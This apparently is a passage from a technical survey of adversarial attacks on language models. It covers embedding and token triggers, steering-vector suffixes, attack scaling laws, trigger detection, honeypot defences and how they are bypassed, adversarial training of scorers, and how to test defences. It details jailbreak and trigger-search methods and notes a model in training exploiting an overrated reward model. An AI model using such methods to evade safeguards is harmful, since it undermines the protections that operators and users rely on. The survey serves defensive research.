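Nobody can type this perturbation, because no spelling makes the model look up a token's stored embedding plus $\delta$. Gao and Oates instead used $\delta$ to choose word swaps. They added it to the embedding of each word in the vocabulary, found the nearest other word, and then made one of these swaps in each sentence. In one example, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the classifier's output changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The new label is correct, because "a bears sniffed" is ungrammatical. Gao and Oates concede that their altered sentences may well be unacceptable.

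### When a vector has to become a token

A harmful embedding can lose its effect when it is replaced with the nearest real token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single embedding that disrupted a model's answers when placed in front of a maths problem, then replaced it with the closest token in the vocabulary. The attack's loss typically returned to its level before the embedding was trained.

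Projecting a trained vector to the nearest token raises the loss, evidently because that token is too far away. The vector itself can tolerate small shifts. In a test of points on the line between two vectors trained from different random starts, the loss stayed low around both ends. After each point was projected to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

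They then tried to make the vector robust to larger shifts by adding random noise to it throughout training. Training still succeeded with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding table, yet projection removed the effect as before. This is consistent with Gao and Oates's random vectors, which show that a model can be unaffected by a random shift and still be sensitive to a particular shift of the same size. The shift from projection is not random.

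Projecting every 300 steps and then continuing training didn't help either. The loss jumped at each projection, and the jumps didn't get smaller. Other distance measures also failed.

These tests used one model, one embedding and ten test problems. There may also be no single token in the vocabulary that has the effect, in which case every projection method would have failed. A researcher could check this by trying every token, since there is only one position to fill. Searches that use projection differently could still work, such as Wen and colleagues' method, which computes each gradient at a real token.

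Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect a gap between the formats in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They study steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. They prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that almost surely no prompt would produce the resulting activations. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, while activations can vary continuously, so nearly all points in activation space correspond to no prompt. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activations match a prompt's at one token position, but they would almost surely stop matching at the next.

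However, an attacker does not need text that reproduces a steering vector's effect on the activations exactly. Akar found suffixes that make a model answer in German by searching for text that imitates such a vector. Akar first added the vector to the activations of Gemma-2-2B at a few fixed positions just before the answer, and the model answered 90% of 30 prompts in German. The search then looked for a 20-token suffix that brought the activations at those positions as close as possible to the steered ones. With a separate suffix for each prompt, 86.7% of the answers were in German. With one shared suffix, the rate was 73.3% on new prompts, and shared suffixes for two other models reached 80.0% and 96.7%.

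So text can reproduce the behaviour even if it can't reproduce the activations. German is a favourable case because a user can ask for it, and a behaviour that no ordinary instruction produces may be harder to trigger. The suffixes were also unreliable on models that weren't used in the search, with success ranging from 95% on two small models to 5% on Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the model Akar had used.

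### Counting control in bits

An attacker who sets a token's embedding chooses hundreds of numbers, while one who types a token chooses one item from a list. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) asked whether this difference in freedom explains why the two attacks differ in strength.

The main comparison uses Pythia-70M, a small language model. In both attacks, the attacker controls the first few tokens of a random context and tries to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The activation attack adds numbers to the vectors that represent those first tokens and adjusts these numbers over 300 gradient steps. Fort calls the vectors activations, but they come straight from the embedding layer, so in this case they are also embeddings. The token attack replaces the tokens one position at a time, in order, trying every token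 in the vocabulary and keeping the best.

Fort measures each attack by its attack multiplier, the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per input token controlled, calculated at the target length where half of the attacks succeed. The multiplier for activation attacks was 24.2, so controlling one token's activations was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens. Token replacement was about 200 times weaker, with a multiplier of about 0.12, so the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one.

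To compare the two fairly, Fort converts both to bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes $\log_2 50{,}304\approx15.6$ bits. The activations of one token are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Dictating one output token through activations therefore used $8{,}192/24.2\approx339$ bits of input, or about 22 for each bit of output. If token replacement needed the same number of input bits per output bit, its multiplier would be

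$$24.2\times\frac{\log_2 50{,}304}{512\times16}\approx0.046$$

The measured value is higher, so the token attack was more effective per bit. Fort suggests this is because training taught the model to respond to tokens, not to arbitrary vectors.

The paper's introduction puts the two attacks within a factor of 2 of each other, but its table of results gives a factor of 2.6. The ratio depends on how three measurements are combined. Dictating one, two and four tokens took 11.7, 16.7 and 33.4 replaced tokens respectively, which gives multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. Fort describes weighting them by the squares of their errors, which gives the most weight to the least precise measurement, the reverse of the usual practice.

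| Way of combining the measurements | Token multiplier | Input tokens per output token | Multiple of the predicted 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's published average | 0.12 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Plain average | 0.108 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| More weight to precise measurements | 0.093 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| One-token targets only | 0.085 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

Reducing the gap from a factor of about 200 to a factor of about 2 is still a good result for such a simple theory. But the prediction depends on how many bits of each number the model uses, and Fort notes that it probably doesn't use all 16. If it used 8, the prediction would double to 0.092, and if it used about 6, the prediction would match the published 0.12. Without a separate measurement of the bits in use, the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

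The measured multiplier also depends on the quality of the search. The token attack used plenty of computation, about 400,000 runs of the model to fill eight positions, but it never went back to change an earlier token. A better search might need fewer tokens, which would raise the multiplier and move it further from the prediction.

Fort made the token comparison on this model only. The activation attack covered eight models, and the number of input bits per output bit ranged from 15 to 25 within the Pythia family and varied more outside it. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same width, but their multipliers were 42.8 and 128.4. Since two models can differ by a factor of 3 under the same attack, a factor of 2.6 between two attacks on one model is not a large discrepancy.

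A later experiment supports some of the activation figures. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one extra input vector to make an unchanged model reproduce a given text. With random words, the longest text was 139 tokens on Pythia-1.4B and 72 on Pythia-410M, close to Fort's multipliers of 128 and 70. The results for Pythia-160M are further apart, at 65 tokens against Fort's 36. The two studies define success differently, so their figures should agree only roughly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the 1,568 tokens in the title, but that text was ordinary prose, much of which a model can predict without the vector. With random words, the same model reproduced 792 tokens.

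Counting bits gives only an upper limit on how many tokens a vector can control. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers per vector, which at 16 bits each could specify about 1,931 tokens. In practice, one vector produced 316 tokens of random words, about a sixth as many. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that capacity grows with a model's depth as well as its width, and attributes capacity to how easily a vector can steer the model's attention. Fort's formula includes width but not depth, so it can't fully explain capacity.

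### One perturbation for several contexts

Fort also made one perturbation serve several contexts at once, each with its own random target. The results fit the law

$$t=\kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

where $t$ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate in each context, $\kappa$ is the attack multiplier, $a$ is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, $f$ is the fraction of each activation vector they may change and $n$ is the number of contexts. For Pythia-1.4B, with a multiplier of 128.4, an attacker who controls one whole activation vector can dictate about 128 tokens in one context or 16 in each of eight. An attacker limited to a quarter of the vector can dictate about 32 in one context. The perturbation has a fixed amount of control to offer, and the contexts have to share it.

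Fort's *Multi-attacks* (2023) uses a simple model to explain why it is hard for one perturbation to give different images different target labels. Suppose a random perturbation moves each image to one of $C$ equally likely labels, independently of the others. It gives one image its target label with probability $1/C$, and gives $n$ images their target labels with probability $(1/C)^n$. With 1,000 labels, that is one in a million for two images and one in a billion for three. Gradient search does far better than chance. Fort used it to find single perturbations that gave each of about 160 images its own randomly chosen label, though some pixel values had to change by more than image attacks usually allow.

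A single shared target is easier to reach than a separate target for each input because inputs respond alike. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, and a word that makes one positive review look negative will often do the same to the next. The attacker then needs only one direction that many inputs have in common. If images responded independently, a shared target would be just as hard as separate ones, because all $n$ images would still have to be given one particular label.

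For this reason, the law is a poor guide to triggers. Each new context uses up part of the attacker's control when it has its own target, but when all the inputs share a target, adding more helps the search find what they have in common. On GoogLeNet, increasing the number of search images from 500 to 10,000 raised the success rate on new images from just over 30% to 79%. Fort measured success on the same 160 images used in the search. A new image would have no assigned label, so there is nothing for the attack to generalise to.

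### Which comparisons are fair

A comparison between formats has to use the same model, inputs and goal function for each. Fort's comparison does this reasonably well, and it fairly measures how much control each format gives. It doesn't fairly measure danger, because far more people can type tokens than can set activations. Fort also didn't limit the size of the activation changes, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Gao and Oates, who limited the length of their vector.

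Fort points to two kinds of system in which outsiders might be able to change the activations. Some models receive retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, and others convert images into vectors that are processed alongside the word vectors. However, someone who submits an image controls only its pixels, and the image encoder may be able to produce only a small fraction of the vectors that Fort's attacker could set.

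*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) directly compares image and text attacks under the same objective. The image attacks did somewhat better with about a third of the computation, but the images occupied 1,024 tokens, compared with 20 for the text, and had no limit on distortion.

Attacks in the same format are easier to compare fairly because their budgets are measured in the same unit. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 token-search methods with equal computation, 15 added tokens each and random targets. It found that the methods' ranking changed from model to model, and that Wallace and colleagues' 2019 search was well behind the leaders.

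Many comparisons between attacks fail because the inputs differ. Gao and Oates's vector left BERT with 58.5% accuracy on film reviews, while the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" left another classifier with 29.1%. The lower figure doesn't show that the trigger does more damage, because it covers positive reviews only. If the vector pushes every review towards one label, accuracy on an even mixture of positive and negative reviews can't fall much below 50%, so 58.5% would be close to the lowest accuracy the vector could cause. To compare the two attacks, a tester would need to run both on the same classifier and report results for positive and negative reviews separately.

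No formula converts a vector of length 0.2 into an equivalent number of tokens. Bits measure the attacker's freedom of choice, but not what a reader would notice or whether the correct answer has changed. A tester can instead run attacks in each format at several budgets, measured in that format's own unit, and report the full curve of results against budget. The results for each format then apply to attackers who can make that kind of change.

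| Format | What the attacker changes | Natural budget | Use of gradients | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Every pixel value, slightly | Largest change to a pixel value, or length of the whole change | Adjust the pixel values directly | Submit an altered image |
| Embeddings of all tokens | The vector for each token, by the same amount | Length of the added vector | Adjust the vector directly | Access inside the model |
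| Activations at chosen positions | The numbers that represent a few tokens | Number of positions, share of each vector and size of the change | Adjust the numbers directly | Access inside the model, or partial control through encoded images or documents |
| Tokens | A string added to the text | Number of tokens or characters | Shortlist tokens, then run the model to choose | Type or paste text |

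## Finding the cause of a failure and testing a defence

A model's owner needs to know why a trigger works to choose a good fix. If an inference model has learned from its training data to treat certain words as signs of contradiction, an attacker who can't use "nobody" because it is blocked can still use "never" or "nothing". Better training data might stop all of these words from working as triggers.

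### Words that give away the label

Wallace and colleagues looked for such words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero for a word equally common under every label and positive for one more common under the given label than overall.

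Suppose three labels are equally common and a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions. The word occurs with that label 2.7 times as often as it would by chance, so its PMI is about 0.99. A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, would score higher, at 1.10. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count to keep rare words from ranking highest. This lowers the common word's score to about 0.84 and the rare word's to almost zero.

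They then ranked all the words in the inference dataset for each label and looked up the trigger words their search had found. All ten trigger words aimed at "contradiction" were in the top 3% for that label, and eight of the ten aimed at "neutral" were in the top 2%. Many of these associations probably come from how the dataset was written, since someone asked for a sentence that is definitely false of a photo can easily write that nobody is there or that the people in it are sleeping.

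Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, because a high rank doesn't prove that the association causes the errors. They took the words with the highest PMI for "contradiction", without any gradient search, and put them in front of hypotheses that follow from the caption. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no" and to 1.5% with "tv". Adding "no" might change the correct answer, as adding "nobody" might, but "tv" isn't a negation.

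Results from Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that PMI doesn't fully explain the failure. When they put the hand-picked word "spaghetti" in front of the same kind of hypothesis, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 19.6%. The model may stop predicting entailment when the hypothesis mentions something that isn't in the caption, and it would often be right to do so. A tester can check this by adding words that are as common as "tv" but have a PMI near zero. If these lower accuracy as much as "tv" does, the association with the label isn't the main cause. A more direct test is to retrain the model on data in which "tv" is equally common under all three labels and see whether it still works as a trigger.

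PMI explains even less about the triggers aimed at "entailment". Half of those ten words ranked below the 85th percentile, and the triggers rarely worked. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because it can't match the words of every caption.

### Reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues adapted the PMI test to models that answer questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. They took the four tokens on either side of each correct answer and measured how strongly each token was associated with the question type. "Because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But the same trigger contains "how", which never appears in that position in the data.

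They also built triggers without a search. They drew words at random from the ten with the highest PMI and kept the best of 20 attempts for each question type. The table compares these triggers with the searched triggers built on two copies of the BiDAF model. Each figure is the share of questions to which BiDAF gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Question type | Searched trigger | High-PMI words | Chosen answer alone | Best of ten shuffles | Moved to the end |
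|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 29.1% | 28.6% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 19.9% | 16.9% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

The high-PMI words added little to the effect of the answer alone, except for "who" questions. Associations between single words and question types therefore explain little of the searched triggers' success.

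Another experiment suggests a better explanation, that the model looks for a phrase of the right type, such as a date, and the trigger makes its own date look like an especially good match. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its first word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and reapplied the triggers. BiDAF gave the attacker's chosen answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and to 96% of "why" questions. These percentages aren't error rates, because "when?" alone has no identifiable right answer. The triggers worked less than half the time on the full questions, so the rest of the question gives the model some protection.

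### Shuffling, moving and deleting

Simple edits to a trigger can also help find the cause of a failure. Three of the four triggers worked nearly as well in at least one shuffled order, so they don't depend on one exact sequence. The "why" trigger does depend on order, perhaps because the word "because" has to be close to the answer.

Moving the trigger can show whether its position matters. At the end of the paragraph, the "when" trigger succeeded on 13.9% of questions, less than half the rate for the date alone at the front. Wallace and colleagues had optimised these triggers for the front, so this result doesn't show that the end of a paragraph is safe. A search for triggers at the end might find more effective ones.

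Deleting a trigger's tokens one at a time shows which ones contribute. On BiDAF, every deletion made the triggers weaker, but some shortened versions did better on the ELMo variant, evidently because the deleted tokens were fitted to BiDAF. When a trigger fails to transfer, a tester should therefore try shorter versions before concluding that the second model doesn't share the weakness.

### A geometric explanation

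PMI needs labels or question types, so it doesn't suit models that write free text. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, propose a geometric explanation for attacks on these models. They studied the trigger that made GPT-2 write abusive text. They conjecture that the trigger, although it looks like nonsense, produces vectors in the same region as the abusive texts used to find it, so the model continues as if it had just read such a text.

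To test this, they sorted sentences into ten groups. One group contained the trigger and three variants of it, another contained the abusive texts used in the search, and a third contained other abusive texts. The other seven contained harmless sentences on various subjects, such as climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors in GPT-2's last layer into a single vector of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, which reduces vectors to fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible.

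In three dimensions, the triggers formed a tight cluster with both groups of abusive text. With up to 250 dimensions and four measures of distance, they were still closest to those two groups on average. Subhash and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other triggers, one promoting the idea of a flat Earth and one opposing vaccination. Both were close to the texts used to find them, but also to texts that argued the opposite. The model also sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination. For these two triggers, closeness seems to reflect the topic more than the opinion.

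Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. They tried three methods and present the one they found most useful. Using the last layer is also a problem because GPT-2 predicts the next word from it. Any prompt that leads to abusive text, for whatever reason, should produce last-layer vectors like those of abusive text. The clustering could therefore be a result of the trigger's success rather than its cause.

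A better test could use the shuffling experiment, in which only six of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words led to coherent abusive text. If the geometric explanation is right, those six should lie closer to the abusive texts than the other 18 do, preferably when measured in an early layer. All 24 contain the same words, so a shared topic couldn't explain the difference.

Another possible cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. Subhash and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that a sentiment classifier attended disproportionately to trigger tokens. However, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) argue that universal suffixes aimed at safety training are strong because they dominate the model's attention just before it answers.

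### Detecting triggers in the input

A defender can try to block texts that contain a trigger without changing the model. Rare words are one sign of a trigger. Song and colleagues found that the words of "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times in the classifier's training data, against 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Fluent triggers use more common words and are easier for a language model to predict. In the inference task, Song and colleagues' eight-word fluent triggers had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the original text, so a perplexity filter strict enough to stop them would also stop much normal text.

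*Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (2024) detects attacks by measuring each token's effect on the classifier rather than how unusual the token looks. The detector removes each token in turn, runs the model on the remaining text and records how much the loss changes. These changes tend to be fairly even in ordinary text. A trigger token has to outweigh the rest of the text, so removing it should change the loss a lot. The detector flags a text if the variation in these changes exceeds a threshold.

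Across four datasets, the defence's best accuracy was 97.17%. At best, it caught 99.6% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean ones. The test sets were half clean and half attacked, which is very different from normal use. If one e-mail in 1,000 contained a trigger, a filter with these rates checking 100,000 e-mails would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 6,800 harmless messages, or 68 for every trigger caught. Short texts are especially difficult because removing "delightful" from a five-word review changes the loss even if the review is clean. An extra check roughly halved the errors on short texts.

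Fluency alone shouldn't help a trigger get past this detector, because a readable phrase must still change the model's output. But redundant words might help. In "sucks lifeless lifeless", which Arockiaraj and colleagues found, removing one "lifeless" leaves the other, so the loss may barely change. A fluent phrase whose words all have a similar effect on the model could escape detection for the same reason. The detector's main tests used triggers from Wallace and colleagues' search, so a tester would need to try fluent ones separately.

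### Planting triggers as traps

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) describes a defence that exploits the attacker's search for triggers. DARCY plants triggers in the model for attackers to find, much as security teams set up fake servers, called honeypots, to attract intruders.

The defender chooses a few words for each label, for example "queen gambit" for "positive". They add these words to some of the negative reviews in the training data, relabel those reviews as positive and train the classifier on all the data. The planted words push the model strongly towards "positive", so an attacker searching for a trigger that does this is likely to find them or something similar. The defender then trains a second network to recognise the pattern that the planted words produce in the classifier's last layer, because the attacker may find near neighbours of those words, which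 a search for the exact words would miss.

Against an attacker who didn't know about the traps, DARCY usually separated attacked from clean texts almost perfectly, with false alarms on less than 1% of clean texts on average. It also barely affected the classifier's performance on clean text. Le and colleagues then tested an attacker who skips the 20 best candidates at each step of the search, since the best ones may be traps. The table gives the share of attacks detected on classifiers based on BERT. In the last column, the defender sets no traps and instead runs the trigger search several times and trains a detector on the results.

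| Dataset | One trap per label | Five traps per label | Detector trained on the defender's own triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 41.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| News topics | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

One trap is clearly too few. Five traps did better than the simpler detector on three of the four datasets, with almost the same rate of false alarms, but did worse on the fourth, the MR film reviews.

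An attacker who knows that DARCY uses traps can build a copy of its detector and search for triggers that the copy misses. This reduced detection almost to zero when each label had one trap, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more. DARCY doesn't withstand a white-box attack if the attacker also has access to the real detector. Detection then dropped sharply however many traps there were, although the drop was smaller with five traps for one type of classifier.

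The defence also deliberately gives the model triggers that work, so the model is more vulnerable than before if the detector fails or is left out when the classifier is deployed. The defence depends on attackers finding these planted triggers rather than others. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) reports that triggers can evade the detector if the model processes the texts containing them much as it processes ordinary texts.

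Fluent triggers may avoid the traps for a different reason. Song and colleagues' search can return only phrases that its text generator produces, and "queen gambit" may not be one of them. Le and colleagues tested variants of the gradient search over single tokens, so their detection rates don't measure how well traps work against searches over whole phrases.

### Training on adversarial examples

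Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data to try to remove the weakness. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with their news classifier. For each training text, they used HotFlip's gradients to flip 20% of the characters at once, which is much faster than a full beam search. They compared this with training on random character changes and on small changes to the character embeddings.

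| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Changed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real character flips protected the model better than training on changed embeddings, although the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that the test attack used beam search, which made it stronger than the attack used in training. They tested only flips, so the model might be less robust to insertions and deletions. The improvement on clean texts was about 47 fewer errors among 7,600 items, which could be due to chance.

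Arockiaraj and colleagues tried adversarial training against universal triggers instead. In each round, they searched for new triggers that would make the current model classify negative reviews as positive, put them in front of training reviews and trained the model again. After 100 rounds, accuracy under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, and accuracy on clean reviews from 82% to 84%. Oddly, they got this result, their best, by training only on reviews with triggers. When they also kept the original reviews in the training set, accuracy under attack reached only 33% and accuracy on clean reviews fell to about 78%.

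The model may have learned to rely less on the first three words, where the triggers always appeared. This would leave it vulnerable to triggers placed elsewhere, which a tester could check by building one for the end of the review. The triggers could also contain praise, such as "captivating", and a model that learned to ignore praise at the start of a review would not necessarily be better.

### Training models that score text

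*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, February 2026) covers many more kinds of attack and training, tested on three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever searches a large collection for passages that match a query. A reranker reads the query together with each of the best matches and sorts those matches more carefully. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model.

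All of these attacks are input-specific. Three of them edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first for a query, or edit a rejected response until it scores higher than the preferred one:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps replace tokens using gradients and need the model's weights.
- Language-model swaps replace words with others that a language model considers plausible in context.

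The other two attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or response and succeeds if the score rises by any amount. Query injection, which applies only to retrievers and rerankers, copies the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

Defining success by ranking avoids some arguments about labels, but not all. The editing attacks could make up to 512 changes and did not have to preserve meaning. In one example, the query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 128 language-model swaps, the passage describes coffee poisoning, which is still a bad answer but no longer completely irrelevant.

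For most of the training methods, Tamber and colleagues altered each text in one step and penalised the model if the altered text scored higher than the original:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the normal training loss, $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ are the scores of the original and altered texts, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty has been used with simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences. For injected queries, the altered passage must not outscore a relevant one. A fourth method shifts the token embeddings in a harmful direction, within a limit, and trains the model to still rank correctly. A fifth trains the model to give paraphrases the same score.

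The table shows the results for rerankers at medium strength. For the editing attacks, the number in brackets is the average number of steps needed, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
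| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Shifted embeddings | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injected text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| All except paraphrases | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit also helped against the others. For example, HotFlip needed 106 steps instead of 62 against models trained on simple edits. Training with shifted embeddings usually helped less, and training on paraphrases hardly helped at all. But training rerankers on edits gave them almost no protection from injected text, and training them on injected text made the editing attacks slightly easier.

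The pattern was similar for retrievers but not for reward models. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on injected sentences, the success rate of simple edits fell from 93.3% to 85.0% and the average number of steps rose from 98 to 163. This improved robustness more than shifting the embeddings did. Whether robustness to one attack carries over to another can therefore depend on the kind of model.

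Combining four of the methods gave the best protection overall, although a method aimed at a single attack sometimes did better against that attack. The next table compares normal training with the combination. Its last row shows each model's average score on standard tests of its ordinary task, without any attack.

| | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
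| HotFlip swaps | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Language-model swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Sentence injection | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.32% | 2.33% → 0.03% |
| Ordinary task | 57.0 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 62.4 | 63.3 → 62.9 |

The combination reduced performance on the ordinary task only a little, if at all. It mostly slowed attackers who used language-model swaps, rather than stopping them. Those swaps don't require the model's weights, so an outsider who can obtain scores could use them too.

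Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models by using them to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. A language model in training is a kind of attacker, since it learns to write whatever scores well, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. They trained the model with a normal reward model and with adversarially trained ones. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the responses from the adversarial version in about 46% of comparisons and those from the normal version in 39–43%, with the rest tied. The gain is small, but there was no restriction on the text the attacker could write.

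A bigger model isn't a substitute for this kind of training. Among three reward models from one family, the version with 3 billion parameters generally resisted attacks better than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

### How a small budget makes a defence look good

Tamber and colleagues used large attack budgets because small ones gave misleading results. They ran the same attack at two budgets on a normal retriever and on one strongly trained against simple edits.

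| Attack budget | Normal retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 8 texts kept, 8 variants of each | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 16 texts kept, 16 variants of each | 99.7% | 78.0% |

With the small budget, training seems to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With a budget 16 times as large, it prevents only 22%. The attack now needs a larger budget, which may be enough to deter someone who has to pay for every query, but the retriever still isn't safe from an attacker with time and the model's weights.

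### What this leaves open for universal triggers

An attacker who has to search for 512 steps for every passage may give up, but a universal attacker searches only once, so needing many steps is less of a deterrent. But a string that must work on many passages may be harder to find, and adversarial training might make it harder still. The 2026 results don't show which effect is larger.

Sentence injection comes closest to a universal attack because it adds text and leaves the original unchanged. But Tamber and colleagues drew the sentences at random, 100 for each text, and reported the average success rate. An attacker would instead look for one sentence that works on most passages. Raina and colleagues found a four-word phrase that raised a grader's scores on new summaries, so such strings exist for at least some scoring models.

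To fill the gap, a tester could search for a single string that pushes a sample of irrelevant passages to the top of the ranking. They would run the search separately against the normal model and the model with combined training, then test each string on new passages and queries. They should also try each string on the other model, because the search against the model with combined training may stall, and the string found on the normal model may work better against it.

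### Testing a defence

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter, and a trigger that used to get 62% of spam through now gets only 5% through. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the filter may have learned to recognise only that string. The tester should build a new trigger from scratch against the retrained filter, with the same access and budget as before. If the new trigger gets 55% through, the retraining has hardly helped. If the defence includes a detector, the search should look for a trigger that gets past both the filter and the detector, as in the test that defeated DARCY.

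If the rebuilt trigger does badly, the next step is to raise the search budget by allowing more rounds, a longer shortlist, a wider beam and more restarts, and to plot the success rate against the computation used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the true success rate is probably higher than the measured one. A curve that levels off is better evidence that the defence works, but the gradients may have become useless, so the tester should also run searches without gradients and try triggers built on the old filter.

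The tester then changes the format of the attack. They can move the trigger to the end of the e-mail, require it to be fluent, insert whole sentences, or apply character edits to the spammer's own words. If they have access to the filter's internals, they can also add the same vector to every embedding. If that attack still works, the filter is still sensitive to small changes, and the defence may only have made those changes harder to produce by editing text. The diagnosis can suggest further attacks. If the old trigger worked because certain words were common in legitimate e-mail, the tester can try other words with a high PMI for "legitimate" without running a search.

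Finally, the tester runs the defended filter on clean e-mails, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every earlier test. They should report errors separately for spam and legitimate mail, and count a detector's false alarms at a realistic rate of attack. They should also include clean texts that contain trigger words. For example, an inference model trained to ignore a stray "nobody" must still recognise that "Nobody is playing a sport" contradicts a caption about a soccer game.
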